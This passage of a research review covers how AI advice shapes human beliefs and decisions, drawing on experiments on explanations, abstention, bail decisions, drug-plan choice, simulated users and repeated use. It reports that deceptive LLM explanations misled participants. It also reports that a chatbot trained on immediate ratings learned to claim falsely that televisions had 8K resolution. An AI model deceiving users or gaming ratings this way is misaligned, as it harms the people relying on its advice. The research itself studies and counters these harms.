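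However, doctors could have produced this pattern without recognising poor advice. If every doctor moved one step towards the recommendation, those who would have chosen an adjacent plan would choose the recommended one, and those who would have been two steps away would choose an adjacent plan. Without advice, more doctors chose plans adjacent to the good recommendations than to the poor ones, so this shift would reduce adjacent choices with good advice and could increase them with poor advice. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because doctors did not give an answer before they saw the advice. The researchers also added this analysis after collecting the data, so it needs a further test.

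### Explanations and tone

To learn what an explanation adds to a recommendation, evaluators need a group that gets the recommendation alone. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) included such a group. Its 589 participants each rated 20 true or false news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI told them the headline was true or false, and they could revise their answer. Each participant received a mixture of honest and deceptive feedback. According to the preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), 289 participants saw only a label such as "This is false", and 300 also saw a reason.

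Deceptive labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Deceptive explanations added 0.32 and 0.72 points to these effects. Because the researchers assigned the two formats at random, this is good evidence that a false reason misleads people more than a false verdict does. The explanations came from GPT-3, which is several generations old, and the researchers filtered them for quality. People were less likely to believe false headlines when the explanation did not logically support its conclusion, which suggests that some participants checked the reasoning.

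Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This is weaker evidence that deception is more persuasive, because deceptive explanations had more room to change ratings if participants already had some idea of the truth. For example, someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one.

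In the purchase experiment by Alessa and colleagues, the summaries differed from the reviews in length as well as framing. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, came closer to changing only the tone. They had an LLM rewrite the same answer in hedged, neutral and emphatic versions, and also varied how much detail it gave. Each of the 304 participants saw every combination of tone and detail, on different claims and opinions, and gave their view on a 100-point scale before and after each response.

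On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after hedged answers, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. People were more likely to switch sides after neutral answers than after hedged ones, while emphatic answers had no significant effect on switching. A study that recorded only switches would have missed part of the emphatic tone's effect. More detailed answers moved people further, but they contained extra facts and sources, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of framing.

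In the factual half of the experiment, the AI was always right, and participants' accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. Hedging hurt them here because it made them less willing to accept correct answers. If the AI had been wrong, the same reluctance would have protected them, so testing whether hedging is good for users requires both right and wrong answers.

People moved away from the AI's position in 19.3% of trials, partly because they sometimes misread which side the AI was on. Wu and colleagues asked participants after every response what the AI's position was, and the answers were wrong in 9.8% of all trials. The share who moved away from the position they thought the AI had taken was 12.2%. The study had no group that answered twice without advice, so some of these changes may be ordinary wavering.

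### When the AI declines to advise

Developers increasingly want AI systems to stay silent when they are likely to be wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how this silence affects how people treat the advice they do receive. The 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two equally good options and two or three clearly worse ones, and the AI only recommended good ones.

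One group always received advice. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the middle four decisions this group saw "No advice available". The researchers picked these two at random so that withholding advice would not improve the quality of the remaining advice. On the last two decisions, both groups got advice under the same rules, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

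| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between "perceived experts", the 30% of users who rated their own skill highest, and everyone else, though the drop among everyone else was not significant by itself. The accuracy of users' first answers did not predict how they responded to abstention, so their response seems to have depended on how skilled they thought they were.

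Wolczynski and colleagues looked separately at perceived experts whose first answer was wrong. Before the AI first abstained, they accepted its advice at similar rates in the groups with abstention (60.6%) and without it (56.7%). Afterwards, the rates were 67.2% and 41.4%. Abstention seems to have prevented a decline more than it increased acceptance.

The researchers attribute this to mental effort. Perceived experts reported a lower burden when the AI sometimes abstained (2.14 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), while other users reported no difference. But in the researchers' analysis, the lower burden accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points.

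Another possible cause is the comparison group. When one group got no advice, the other got a recommendation for the second good option, even if they had already chosen the first. Being told to swap one good answer for another might well make a confident person stop listening. The researchers found no sign that people who encountered more disagreement accepted less advice later, but the study included only 115 perceived experts, so they could have missed such an effect. A third group that received advice without these needless suggestions would help settle the question.

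Accepting more advice does not always improve decisions, since people who had already picked a good option gained nothing by switching. However, an exploratory analysis found that abstention had a better effect on final accuracy for perceived experts than for others. The experiment leaves out the main benefit of systems that abstain, which is withholding wrong answers. It shows a side effect that developers would have to add to or subtract from that benefit.

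### Judges and the decisions they didn't make

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer or had experts to supply one. In real decisions, the right answer may depend on something that never happened. A judge who keeps someone in jail before trial doesn't find out what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees.

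*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compare a human alone, a human with AI and an AI alone despite this problem. It applies the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. A scoring system, the Public Safety Assessment, uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge received the scores and recommendation.

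They count two kinds of error. A wrong release is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and needless bail is cash bail for someone who would have caused no problems on a signature bond. Nobody can count the second kind directly. But because the researchers assigned cases at random, the share of people who would have caused no problems should be the same in both groups. Take an invented example with 100 people in each:

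| | Judge alone | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no problems | 60 | 63 |
| Signature bond, problems | 15 | 12 |
| Cash bail | 25 | 25 |

Suppose that *s* people in each group would cause no problems on a signature bond. The judge alone then imposes needless bail on *s* − 60 of them, and the judge with the score on *s* − 63. The evaluator doesn't know *s*, but it cancels out when she subtracts one count from the other, so the score prevented three cases of needless bail. It also prevented three wrong releases, for a total of six fewer errors per 100 people. If she considers needless bail half as bad as a wrong release, the weighted improvement is 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5.

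The method assumes that the score affects an arrested person's behavior only through the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge told the person their score and they behaved differently as a result. It also assumes that seeing scores in some cases doesn't change how the judge decides others. The researchers used only first arrests to make this more plausible, but a judge could still learn how the formula works and apply it from memory.

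Evaluating the algorithm by itself is harder because no group in the trial left the decision to it. When the algorithm and the judge agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the difference between their error rates depends only on cases where they disagree. In the group where the judge did not see the recommendation, the algorithm favoured bail and the judge chose a signature bond in 20.7% of cases, and the outcomes show who was right. In another 9.4%, the algorithm favoured a signature bond and the judge imposed bail, so nobody knows what would have happened under a signature bond. The algorithm might have been right in all of these cases or in none, so the difference in error rates can only be estimated as a range. Data from that group alone would give a range about 19 percentage points wide, but using data from both groups can narrow it.

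In the trial's interim data, the judge agreed with the algorithm in 75.5% of cases after seeing its recommendation and in 69.9% without it, but the rate of wrong decisions did not change. The algorithm alone made significantly more errors in predicting missed court dates and violent crime than the judge did with or without its help, mainly because it would have imposed bail unnecessarily more often. Replacing the judge with an LLM also gave worse results. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

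This definition of error ignores whether bail would have helped. If someone would miss court either way, cash bail counts as the correct decision although it achieves nothing. An earlier framework by Imai and colleagues separates these people from those whom bail would keep from missing court, but it needs stronger assumptions because nobody can observe the same person both with and without bail.

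### Predicting what the AI would say

In research on AI explanations, the similar-sounding term "counterfactual simulatability" has a different meaning, which is whether an explanation lets someone predict how the AI would answer a changed question. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use it to test whether the reasoning that LLMs write out reflects how they reach their answers. For example, they add a hint to a question, such as that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. A second LLM reads the first one's reasoning and predicts what it would answer without the hint. The prediction should be easier if the reasoning identifies the hint as decisive. They compare these predictions with ones made from the answer alone to measure how much the reasoning helps.

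Here the evaluator changes the question and observes the AI, whereas in a counterfactual response comparison she changes the AI's response and observes the user. An explanation can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Suppose a chatbot recommends the fund that returned 8% and explains that it always picks the fund with the highest return before fees. A user can predict its recommendation for any pair of funds, but may still follow its advice and end up with less money than if she had never asked. Hase and Potts don't require the AI to rely on good evidence, so a model trained with their method might defer to the professor as much as before, as long as this appears in its reasoning.

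## Modelling how advice changes beliefs, search and choices

An experiment can show that more travellers file claims on time when a chatbot's answer begins with the deadline, but not why. The new wording may have changed what they believe about the deadline, prompted them to look up their policy, or made them more worried about losing the money. Knowing the reason helps an evaluator predict effects she hasn't tested. If the wording worked by telling people about the deadline, it won't help customers who already know it. If it worked by prompting people to check their policy, it might also protect them when the chatbot gets the deadline wrong.

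An impact model explicitly describes the steps by which advice changes beliefs, information search, choices and outcomes. It has to fit the differences that experiments measure, but it also predicts the effects of other advice and the effects on other users. Several models can usually fit the same data, so evaluators have to find out which predicts well.

### Choosing a drug plan

Medicare, the American public health insurance for people over 65, lets its members buy cover for prescription drugs from private insurers. In late 2016, Californians could choose from 22 plans, whose cost to each person depended on the drugs they took. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, describe a trial that randomly assigned 1,185 patients of a Californian medical group to one of three groups:

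- The control group got a reminder that they could change plans and links to public resources, such as the government's plan finder.
- The information group got an online tool that imported their list of drugs and showed what each plan would cost them in total, along with the government's quality rating of up to five stars.
- The expert group got the same tool with a score out of 100 for each plan. It marked the three highest-scoring plans as "recommended for you".

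The score combined only the cost and the star rating, both of which the information group could also see. Both versions of the tool listed the plans in order of score, so the order can't explain any difference between the versions.

In the control group, 28% of people switched plans. The share was one percentage point higher in the information group, which could easily be chance, and eight points higher in the expert group. People in the control group cut their expected costs for the next year by an average of $112, and those in the expert group saved $94 more than that. The extra saving in the information group was about half as large and not statistically significant. The difference in switching between the two versions of the tool was borderline significant, so it is unclear how much the score added.

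These averages include the one-fifth of people who never opened the tool. Among those who did, the expert version raised switching by ten points. The expert version doesn't seem to have worked by saving people effort, since the expert group was eight points more likely than the control group to spend over an hour choosing a plan.

### Learning and interpretation

The score contained no new facts about the plans, so why would it change anyone's choice? Bundorf and colleagues suggest that advice can affect a choice in two ways. It can change what people believe about a product's features, which they call learning, or how much weight people give to those features, which they call interpretation. In their model, person *i* picks the plan *j* with the highest perceived value

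*u*ᵢⱼ = *β*ᵢ × *φ*ᵢⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ,

where *φ* stands for the features that she believes the plan has, *β* for the weight she gives each of them, and *ε* for any other reasons she has for liking the plan. Learning changes *φ* and interpretation changes *β*.

Suppose plan A has four stars and costs $900 a year, and plan B has three stars and costs $500. A woman who would pay $600 for an extra star wrongly believes that both plans have three, so she prefers B. The tool shows her that A has four stars, and she switches to A because the extra star is worth more to her than the $400 it costs. Then she sees that the tool scores B higher, decides that a star is worth only $378 to her, and goes back to B. The tool changed both her beliefs and her weights, but a study that recorded only her final choice would have found no effect.

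A single choice can't show which of the two changed, because someone who passes up a four-star plan may not know about the fourth star or may not care about it. The trial's design separates these explanations. The information tool described the plans but not how much each feature should matter, so Bundorf and colleagues attribute differences between the control and information groups to learning. The expert tool added only a judgement about how to weigh the same features, so they attribute differences between the information and expert groups to interpretation. This assumes the groups started with the same weights. Random assignment makes that likely, and the researchers found no differences when they analysed the plans people had chosen before the trial.

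They then estimated how much weight each group gave to cost, stars and three popular brands, and found that the weights differed in both comparisons. In the published version, *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2024), people who saw the score were willing to pay 37% less for an extra star and 14% less for the most popular brand than people who had only the information.

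The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. In a 2022 revision of the working paper, the information group valued an extra star at $740, although the average person would have spent only $843 a year in the plan the algorithm recommended. People seem unlikely to pay nearly twice as much for one star, so the model's estimate may include the value of other things they liked about higher-rated plans.

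The split between learning and interpretation also rests on assumptions that might not hold. The researchers acknowledge that the control group may have considered only a few plans, whereas the tool listed all of them. Some of what looks like learning could therefore come from seeing more options. The expert group also used the tool much more intensively than the information group, on a measure that included how often people opened explanations of plan features. The expert group may therefore have learned more facts, which would appear as interpretation in the model.

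Some people may have followed the "recommended for you" label without changing their minds about brands. Because the score ignores brands, the model's estimate of how much they care about brands would fall anyway. An evaluator could test for this by asking people to choose from a new list of plans without scores. They should still care less about brands if their weights had changed, but return to their old preferences if they had only followed the label.

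### Better weights or manipulated ones

Even if the score did change people's weights, it is hard to say whether this helped them. Economists usually judge whether a choice is good for someone by the preferences her choices reveal, but here the answer depends on whether we use her preferences from before or after the advice. By her old weights, the woman who ended up with plan B lost a star worth $600 to save $400, so she is $200 worse off. By her new weights, she gave up $378 in value to save the same $400, so she is $22 better off.

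Bundorf and colleagues judged people's choices by several standards. By cost alone, people would give up an average of $129 to $239 a year by not choosing the algorithm's top plan, depending on which group's weights they used to choose. But this treats any money spent on quality or a trusted brand as wasted. They also calculated that people lose an average of $82 a year by choosing with the control group's weights, if the expert group's weights reflect their real interests. That assumes the advice was right, which is the point in dispute.

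The score plausibly helped, because few people know how to work out what an insurance plan's features are worth to them, and their attachment to a brand may come mostly from advertising. But the algorithm traded off cost against quality in the same way for everyone. It also left out good reasons for staying with an insurer, such as the insurer having always answered the phone.

Tarsney's test for manipulation relies on the user's own well-informed view, so it doesn't clearly settle the matter. Both groups could see the cost and the stars, and a person's well-informed view of how much a star is worth may depend on whose argument they heard last. An evaluator could at least show people how the score weighs cost against quality, let them change the weighting, and ask them after a year in the plan whether they would choose it again.

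The algorithm in the trial was not designed to serve a commercial interest. Bundorf and colleagues worry that someone with a stake in the result could use the same effect to manipulate people's preferences, for instance an insurer that built a score favouring its own brand. Basing the weights on what similar customers chose would avoid imposing one expert's view, but the researchers point out that it would also reproduce those customers' mistakes.

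Only 4% of the 29,451 patients the researchers invited took part in the trial. The researchers also used their data to predict how the tool would have affected everyone they invited, based on ten characteristics, including age, number of prescriptions and use of online medical records. They predicted that it would have raised switching by three to four percentage points more among those who didn't take part than among those who did. Among people offered the tool, those who opened it would have been 17 points more likely to switch plans without it than those who didn't open it. If this is right, offering such a tool mostly reaches the people who need it least. But the data were too noisy to rule out that the tool affects everyone equally, so the prediction still needs testing on people who don't normally volunteer.

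### Advice that makes checking seem pointless

In the Medicare model, the tool supplies all the new information. But users can often look for more themselves, as when a doctor orders a test or a policyholder reads her policy. Advice can change how much they look. Economists study this with models of rational inattention, in which people gather information only as long as it seems worth the effort.

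Suppose a user faces a yes-or-no decision. A right decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0. If she guesses, she is right half the time, so her expected payoff is 0.50. Checking makes her right 85% of the time but lowers her payoff by 0.12, so her expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.12 = 0.73. This is higher than 0.50, so she checks.

Now an AI gives her free advice that is right 80% of the time. If she follows it without checking, her net benefit is 0.80. If she also checks, and the check's errors are independent of the AI's, she should believe the check whenever the two disagree. She would then be right 85% of the time, and her net benefit would still be 0.73. So she stops checking, which raises her net benefit from 0.73 to 0.80 but lowers her accuracy from 85% to 80%.

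In general, she checks only if doing so raises her accuracy by more than 12 percentage points.

| Advice right in | Does she check? | Final accuracy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | Yes | 85% | 0.73 |
| 70% | Yes | 85% | 0.73 |
| 75% | No | 75% | 0.75 |
| 80% | No | 80% | 0.80 |
| 90% | No | 90% | 0.90 |

If a developer improves the AI's accuracy from 70% to 75%, an output-only test will show an improvement, but the user's accuracy will fall by ten points. She already judges the AI's accuracy correctly, so telling her how often it is wrong would change nothing. In this model, making checking easier could help instead. If the AI linked to the relevant clause of the policy and this reduced the effort of checking to 0.04, she would check again and be right 85% of the time.

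Whether the fall in accuracy counts as harm depends on who suffers from the errors. Someone choosing headphones for herself is better off at 0.80, and it would be odd to insist that she do more research. But a doctor who skips a test saves her own time, while the patient bears the consequences.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) analyses a more general model in which users choose how thoroughly to check, and the effort required depends on how much uncertainty the check removes. The simplified example above falls outside this model. Chen and colleagues prove that, in their model, advice never lowers the average quality of decisions when there are only two possible states of the world, such as "covered" and "not covered".

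Roughly, their user keeps checking until she is confident enough to act. If the advice leaves her less confident than that, she checks until she reaches that level. If it makes her more confident than that, she ends up more confident than she would have been alone. The user in the example can buy only one complete check at a fixed price, so her confidence without advice is higher than the level at which she no longer bothers to check.

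Advice can make decisions worse in their model too when there are three possible states. In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients for whom treatment may be very useful, slightly useful or harmful. An AI then identifies every severe case. The percentages of patients treated come from solving the model.

| Type of patient | Share of patients | Value of treatment | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
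|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10% | +3 | 86% | 100% |
| Low-risk | 30% | +1 | 44% | 0% |
| Harmed by treatment | 60% | −3 | 1% | 0% |

Without the AI, the doctor tests everyone, which also identifies many of the low-risk patients who would benefit a little from treatment. With the AI, she treats the severe cases and stops testing, because treatment would harm two-thirds of the remaining patients and finding the other third is no longer worth the cost of testing to her. The average benefit per patient falls from 0.364 to 0.300, but the benefit net of testing costs rises from 0.120 to 0.300. The AI is never wrong about who is severely ill. The loss in average benefit falls entirely on the low-risk patients whom treatment would have helped, and the AI was not designed to find them.

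Advice can also redirect attention. In another example from Chen and colleagues, advice makes a routine category seem more likely, so the user puts less effort into telling three urgent categories apart. The loss in this example is under 1%. They also prove that making advice easier to interpret can lower the quality of decisions, because users become more willing to skip their own checks.

These results are theoretical and assume that users know exactly how accurate the AI is and draw the right conclusions. Someone who overestimates the AI would probably stop checking even sooner. But the model does include checking, which most of the experiments so far did not measure. Chen and colleagues recommend that audits record follow-up tests, reviews of records and searches alongside final decisions. An evaluator could then distinguish a doctor who checked the AI's answer and agreed with it from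 one who never checked.

### Simulating the consequences before rating the advice

A simulated user is also an impact model, because it predicts what a person would ask or choose after a given response. Its steps are much harder to inspect because they take place inside an LLM rather than in an equation. But unlike the models above, it can hold a conversation, and developers can run it thousands of times while training a chatbot.

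Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the chatbot learns to give answers that get high ratings. People usually give these ratings straight after the conversation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this rewards a chatbot for raising false hopes, since a customer who believes she has found the right television will rate the advice highly until it arrives. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating:

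1. A simulated customer asks the chatbot about three products and decides which one to buy, if any.
2. A second simulation works out what happens next, such as whether the product has the feature the customer needed.
3. A simulated rater sees this outcome and compares the service with that of another conversation.
4. The chatbot learns from the comparison.

The chatbot can influence what the customer expects, but not what the simulation shows about the product, so once she has made her choice, exaggerating can't earn it a better rating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate. They are right about the incentive to exaggerate, but training on an inaccurate simulation could still lead the chatbot to recommend the wrong things.

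The experiments used small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which are now several generations old. When training used immediate ratings, simulated customers became more satisfied over time, but the actual value of their purchases fell below zero. The chatbot had learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

Then 200 people each shopped with one of two trained chatbots. Participants knew what they needed, asked about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service immediately and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs. An unsuitable purchase scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1 depending on its price.

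| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Customers would have rated the two chatbots about equally in a satisfaction survey at the end of the conversation. The result is also encouraging for the use of simulated users, because training with simulated customers led real customers to make better decisions.

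But the task was unusually simple. Each customer had one main requirement, participants chose their questions from a short menu, and the outcome was clear as soon as the product arrived. For a pension or a course of treatment, the simulation would have to predict outcomes that take years and depend partly on luck. People who bought nothing also got no information about the products they had turned down, so a chatbot that talked customers out of good purchases would have caused little visible regret, although the value score would have reflected the missed opportunity.

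### Comparing simulated users with real ones

The Oxford trial tested only one kind of simulated patient. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. Both groups played customers of an airline or an online shop in the same 165 tasks, such as booking a flight, with the same AI agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

The simulated customers were more polite and talkative than the real ones and gave more information at once. The table shows percentages of messages when GPT-4o was the simulator.

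| | Real people | Simulated by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Tried a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A customer who gives her name, email address and order number in one message is easier to help than one who writes "Hi, I need help with a return". The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Most of the general-purpose simulators overstated the agent's performance.

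Zhou and colleagues also combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Newer models weren't reliably better, and GPT-5 scored slightly below Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and smaller model. Four models trained specifically to imitate users scored lower still. Telling a simulator how real customers behave made some of its behaviour more realistic but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

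Simulators also rate agents more generously than real customers do. On average, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than customers did, and was more willing to use it again. Customers' ratings also need careful interpretation. Of the tasks that the benchmark's automatic check marked as failed, customers considered 70.6% successful. Zhou and colleagues see this mainly as a weakness of the check, which compares the final database with a single expected result. That is probably part of the explanation, but customers can also be satisfied with a booking that is wrong.

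*Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that simulated customers ask more questions and are more polite than real ones, and concluded that they are unreliable stand-ins. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), an LLM judge rated how much 998 real messages and LLM-written versions of them sounded like a user. The real messages averaged 4.07 and the imitations 2.94, with the largest gap in how they paced information. Training simulators on real conversations may help. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which simulators trained this way made AI assistants look substantially worse by exposing weaknesses that more cooperative simulators had hidden.

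A simulation doesn't need to resemble people in every respect to be useful. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a preregistered experiment in which people led teams of AI agents and, separately, teams of humans. The leaders' results with the two kinds of team had a correlation of 0.81, which showed the researchers that AI agents were a good substitute for that purpose.

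The evidence supports using simulated users to find obvious faults and narrow a long list of designs. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Developers can also use simulated users for training if they test the result with people, as Liang and colleagues did. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) suggests an intermediate check without human participants. In that study, testing assistants trained with different simulators against simulators they hadn't trained with reproduced a performance gap that also appeared with real people.

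The evidence doesn't support using simulated users to estimate how many people will misunderstand an answer. Most of these studies measured how users talk and whether an agent completed its task, and none tested whether a simulator reproduces real readers' false beliefs. Agreement among several simulators doesn't solve this, because they could all be too attentive in the same way and, for example, catch a deadline that a real traveller would overlook.

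### What an impact model has to predict

A model that fits the data it was built from may still predict badly. An evaluator should therefore test it on people whose data she didn't use to build it. Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend using separate sets of human conversations to improve a simulator and to test it. The new people should include the kinds of user that the original study missed, which for the Medicare model would mean patients who ignored the invitation. The model should also predict more accurately than a simple guess, such as that everyone will respond like the average participant.

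Testing new people with the same advice isn't enough, because different explanations can predict the same result. Suppose the Medicare tool began to credit good customer service, so that different plans came out on top. If people had only followed the label, they would move to the new top plans whatever those plans were like. If they had come to care less about brands, many should resist a recommendation for an expensive plan from a well-known insurer. The evaluator should write down each model's prediction before running the experiment.

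Finally, the predictions should be about what people do. Bundorf and colleagues had to rely on participants' reports of their plans, because the medical group's records didn't show which plans they had. To reduce errors, they counted someone as having switched only if she said so and named a different plan from before. Enrolment records would have been better evidence. To model information search, an evaluator needs to know which pages people opened or which tests they ordered, since someone who says she checked the policy may only have meant to.

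## Effects of repeated use

Most experiments so far have lasted a single session, but many people use an AI system for months and change how they use it over that time. A traveller may look up her insurance policy the first time a chatbot tells her she is covered, then stop checking once it has been right about five trips in a row. A nurse who gets too many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones. A doctor may learn which cases the AI gets wrong, or get out of practice at deciding without it. A single-session study can therefore make an AI look better or worse than it will be in regular use.

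In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 192 LLM users from the German-speaking world described how experience had changed their habits. They said they had learned to judge how plausible an answer was. They often checked answers that mattered for their work or private lives, but typically accepted everyday ones unchecked. These self-reports don't show whether their judgments of plausibility had become more accurate or only more confident.

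### Four effects

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that together describe how an AI's influence changes with use. Let *Y*ₜ(past, now) be people's average accuracy on their *t*-th decision, where "past" and "now" are each 1 with the AI and 0 without it. For example, *Y*ₜ(1, 0) is the accuracy of people who had the AI for every earlier decision but not for this one.

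Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time if they have never used the AI, 80% when they first use it, 76% after long use, and 64% if they then lose access to it.

| Effect | Comparison | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global (*τ*) | Always assisted or never assisted | *Y*ₜ(1, 1) − *Y*ₜ(0, 0) | 76 − 70 = +6 |
| Immediate (*δ*) | Assisted for the first time or never assisted | *Y*ₜ(0, 1) − *Y*ₜ(0, 0) | 80 − 70 = +10 |
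| Habituation (*Δ*) | Always assisted or assisted for the first time | *Y*ₜ(1, 1) − *Y*ₜ(0, 1) | 76 − 80 = −4 |
| Skilling (*λ*) | Assistance just withdrawn or never assisted | *Y*ₜ(1, 0) − *Y*ₜ(0, 0) | 64 − 70 = −6 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, here 10 − 4 = 6. A single-session study measures something close to the immediate effect, so it would overstate the AI's lasting benefit by 4 points. Such a study could also understate the benefit. If an unfamiliar tool first lowered accuracy by 5 points and practice then added 9, a hospital that tested it for one afternoon would reject a tool that eventually raises accuracy by 4 points.

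The signs can also help in choosing a remedy. When an AI does harm at first and helps later, Wang and Baiocchi recommend realistic training before people use it on real cases, or an interface that is easier to learn. When the benefit fades, they suggest refresher training, or showing advice only when it is likely to help. But the benefit can fade because people follow the AI blindly or because they ignore it, and the four numbers look the same either way. Wang and Baiocchi would interview people to find out which. An evaluator could also compare how often people follow right and wrong advice early and late in the trial.

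A benefit can shrink over time even without habituation. Suppose the AI raises doctors' accuracy by 13 points in the first month and by 6 in the sixth. If doctors who first receive it in the sixth month gain only 10 points, perhaps because everyone has become more experienced with these cases, then 3 of the 7 lost points are unrelated to repeated use and the other 4 are due to habituation.

The skilling effect matters only when the AI is unavailable. If the doctors in the example have to work without it in one case in ten, their accuracy is 0.9 × 76 + 0.1 × 64 = 74.8%, still well above the 70% they would have achieved had they never used it. Their accuracy would fall below 70% only if the AI were unavailable in more than half of cases. A positive skilling effect would mean that people had learned something from the AI that they could use without it. Students who practise with an AI but sit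 the exam alone depend entirely on this effect.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether experienced doctors lose skills. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI during the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced an AI that spots growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after.

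The drop is large enough to worry about, but the patients, the season or the clinics' routines may have differed between the two periods. Ruling this out would have required a comparison group of similar doctors who worked in the same months and went without the AI throughout.

### Starting and stopping at different times

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that includes such a group and measures all four effects. In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, which many hospitals already know, everyone begins without the new tool and chance decides when each person or ward starts using it. Their "stepped double wedge" adds people who begin with the tool and lose it at different times, as well as people who always or never have it. With four periods, there are eight groups:

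| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Start in 2 | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Start in 3 | – | – | AI | AI |
| Start in 4 | – | – | – | AI |
| Stop in 2 | AI | – | – | – |
| Stop in 3 | AI | AI | – | – |
| Stop in 4 | AI | AI | AI | – |

In period 3, the "always" and "stop in 4" groups have had the AI in every period so far, and the "never" and "start in 4" groups have never had it. The difference between these two pairs is the global effect. The "start in 3" group is using the AI for the first time. Comparing this group with those who have never had the AI gives the immediate effect, and comparing it with those who have always had the AI gives the habituation effect. The "stop in 3" group has just lost the AI, so its results show the skilling effect. All the groups are working in the same period, so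 a change in the season or the patients affects them alike.

The drawback of this design is that many participants contribute little to any one estimate. Only four of the eight groups help to measure the global effect in period 3, and only two in period 4. A trial that gives half its participants the AI throughout and the other half no AI would use everyone, so it is better for researchers who need only the global effect or can recruit few people.

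The number of groups also grows quickly. Wang and Baiocchi's formulas assume one decision per period, and a trial with *T* periods has 2*T* groups. In the trials they reviewed, the median participant made 28 decisions, which would require 56 groups, but the median trial had only 89 participants. An evaluator could reduce this to eight groups by letting people start and stop only after blocks of seven decisions, but would then measure less precisely how quickly people adapt.

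The trial is also harder to run. A hospital's software has to store a schedule for every doctor and track each doctor's place in it. Doctors also talk to each other about the AI and compete for the same intensive care beds, so one doctor's access to the AI may affect another's decisions. If so, the evaluator has to assign whole wards or hospitals to each schedule, and the trial needs many more wards or hospitals.

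### When chance decides case by case

Randomly assigning the AI's help case by case would be easier. This works well if each decision is independent of the earlier ones, but the result is biased if people adapt, because everyone in the trial gets a medium amount of exposure to the AI.

If the doctors in the example used the AI in half their cases and adapted half as much, their accuracy would settle at 78% with the AI and 67% without it. The trial would show a gain of 11 points, but giving the AI to everyone all the time would raise accuracy by only 6 points, from the original 70% to 76%. The doctors' loss of skill makes the AI look more useful because it lowers their accuracy in the comparison cases.

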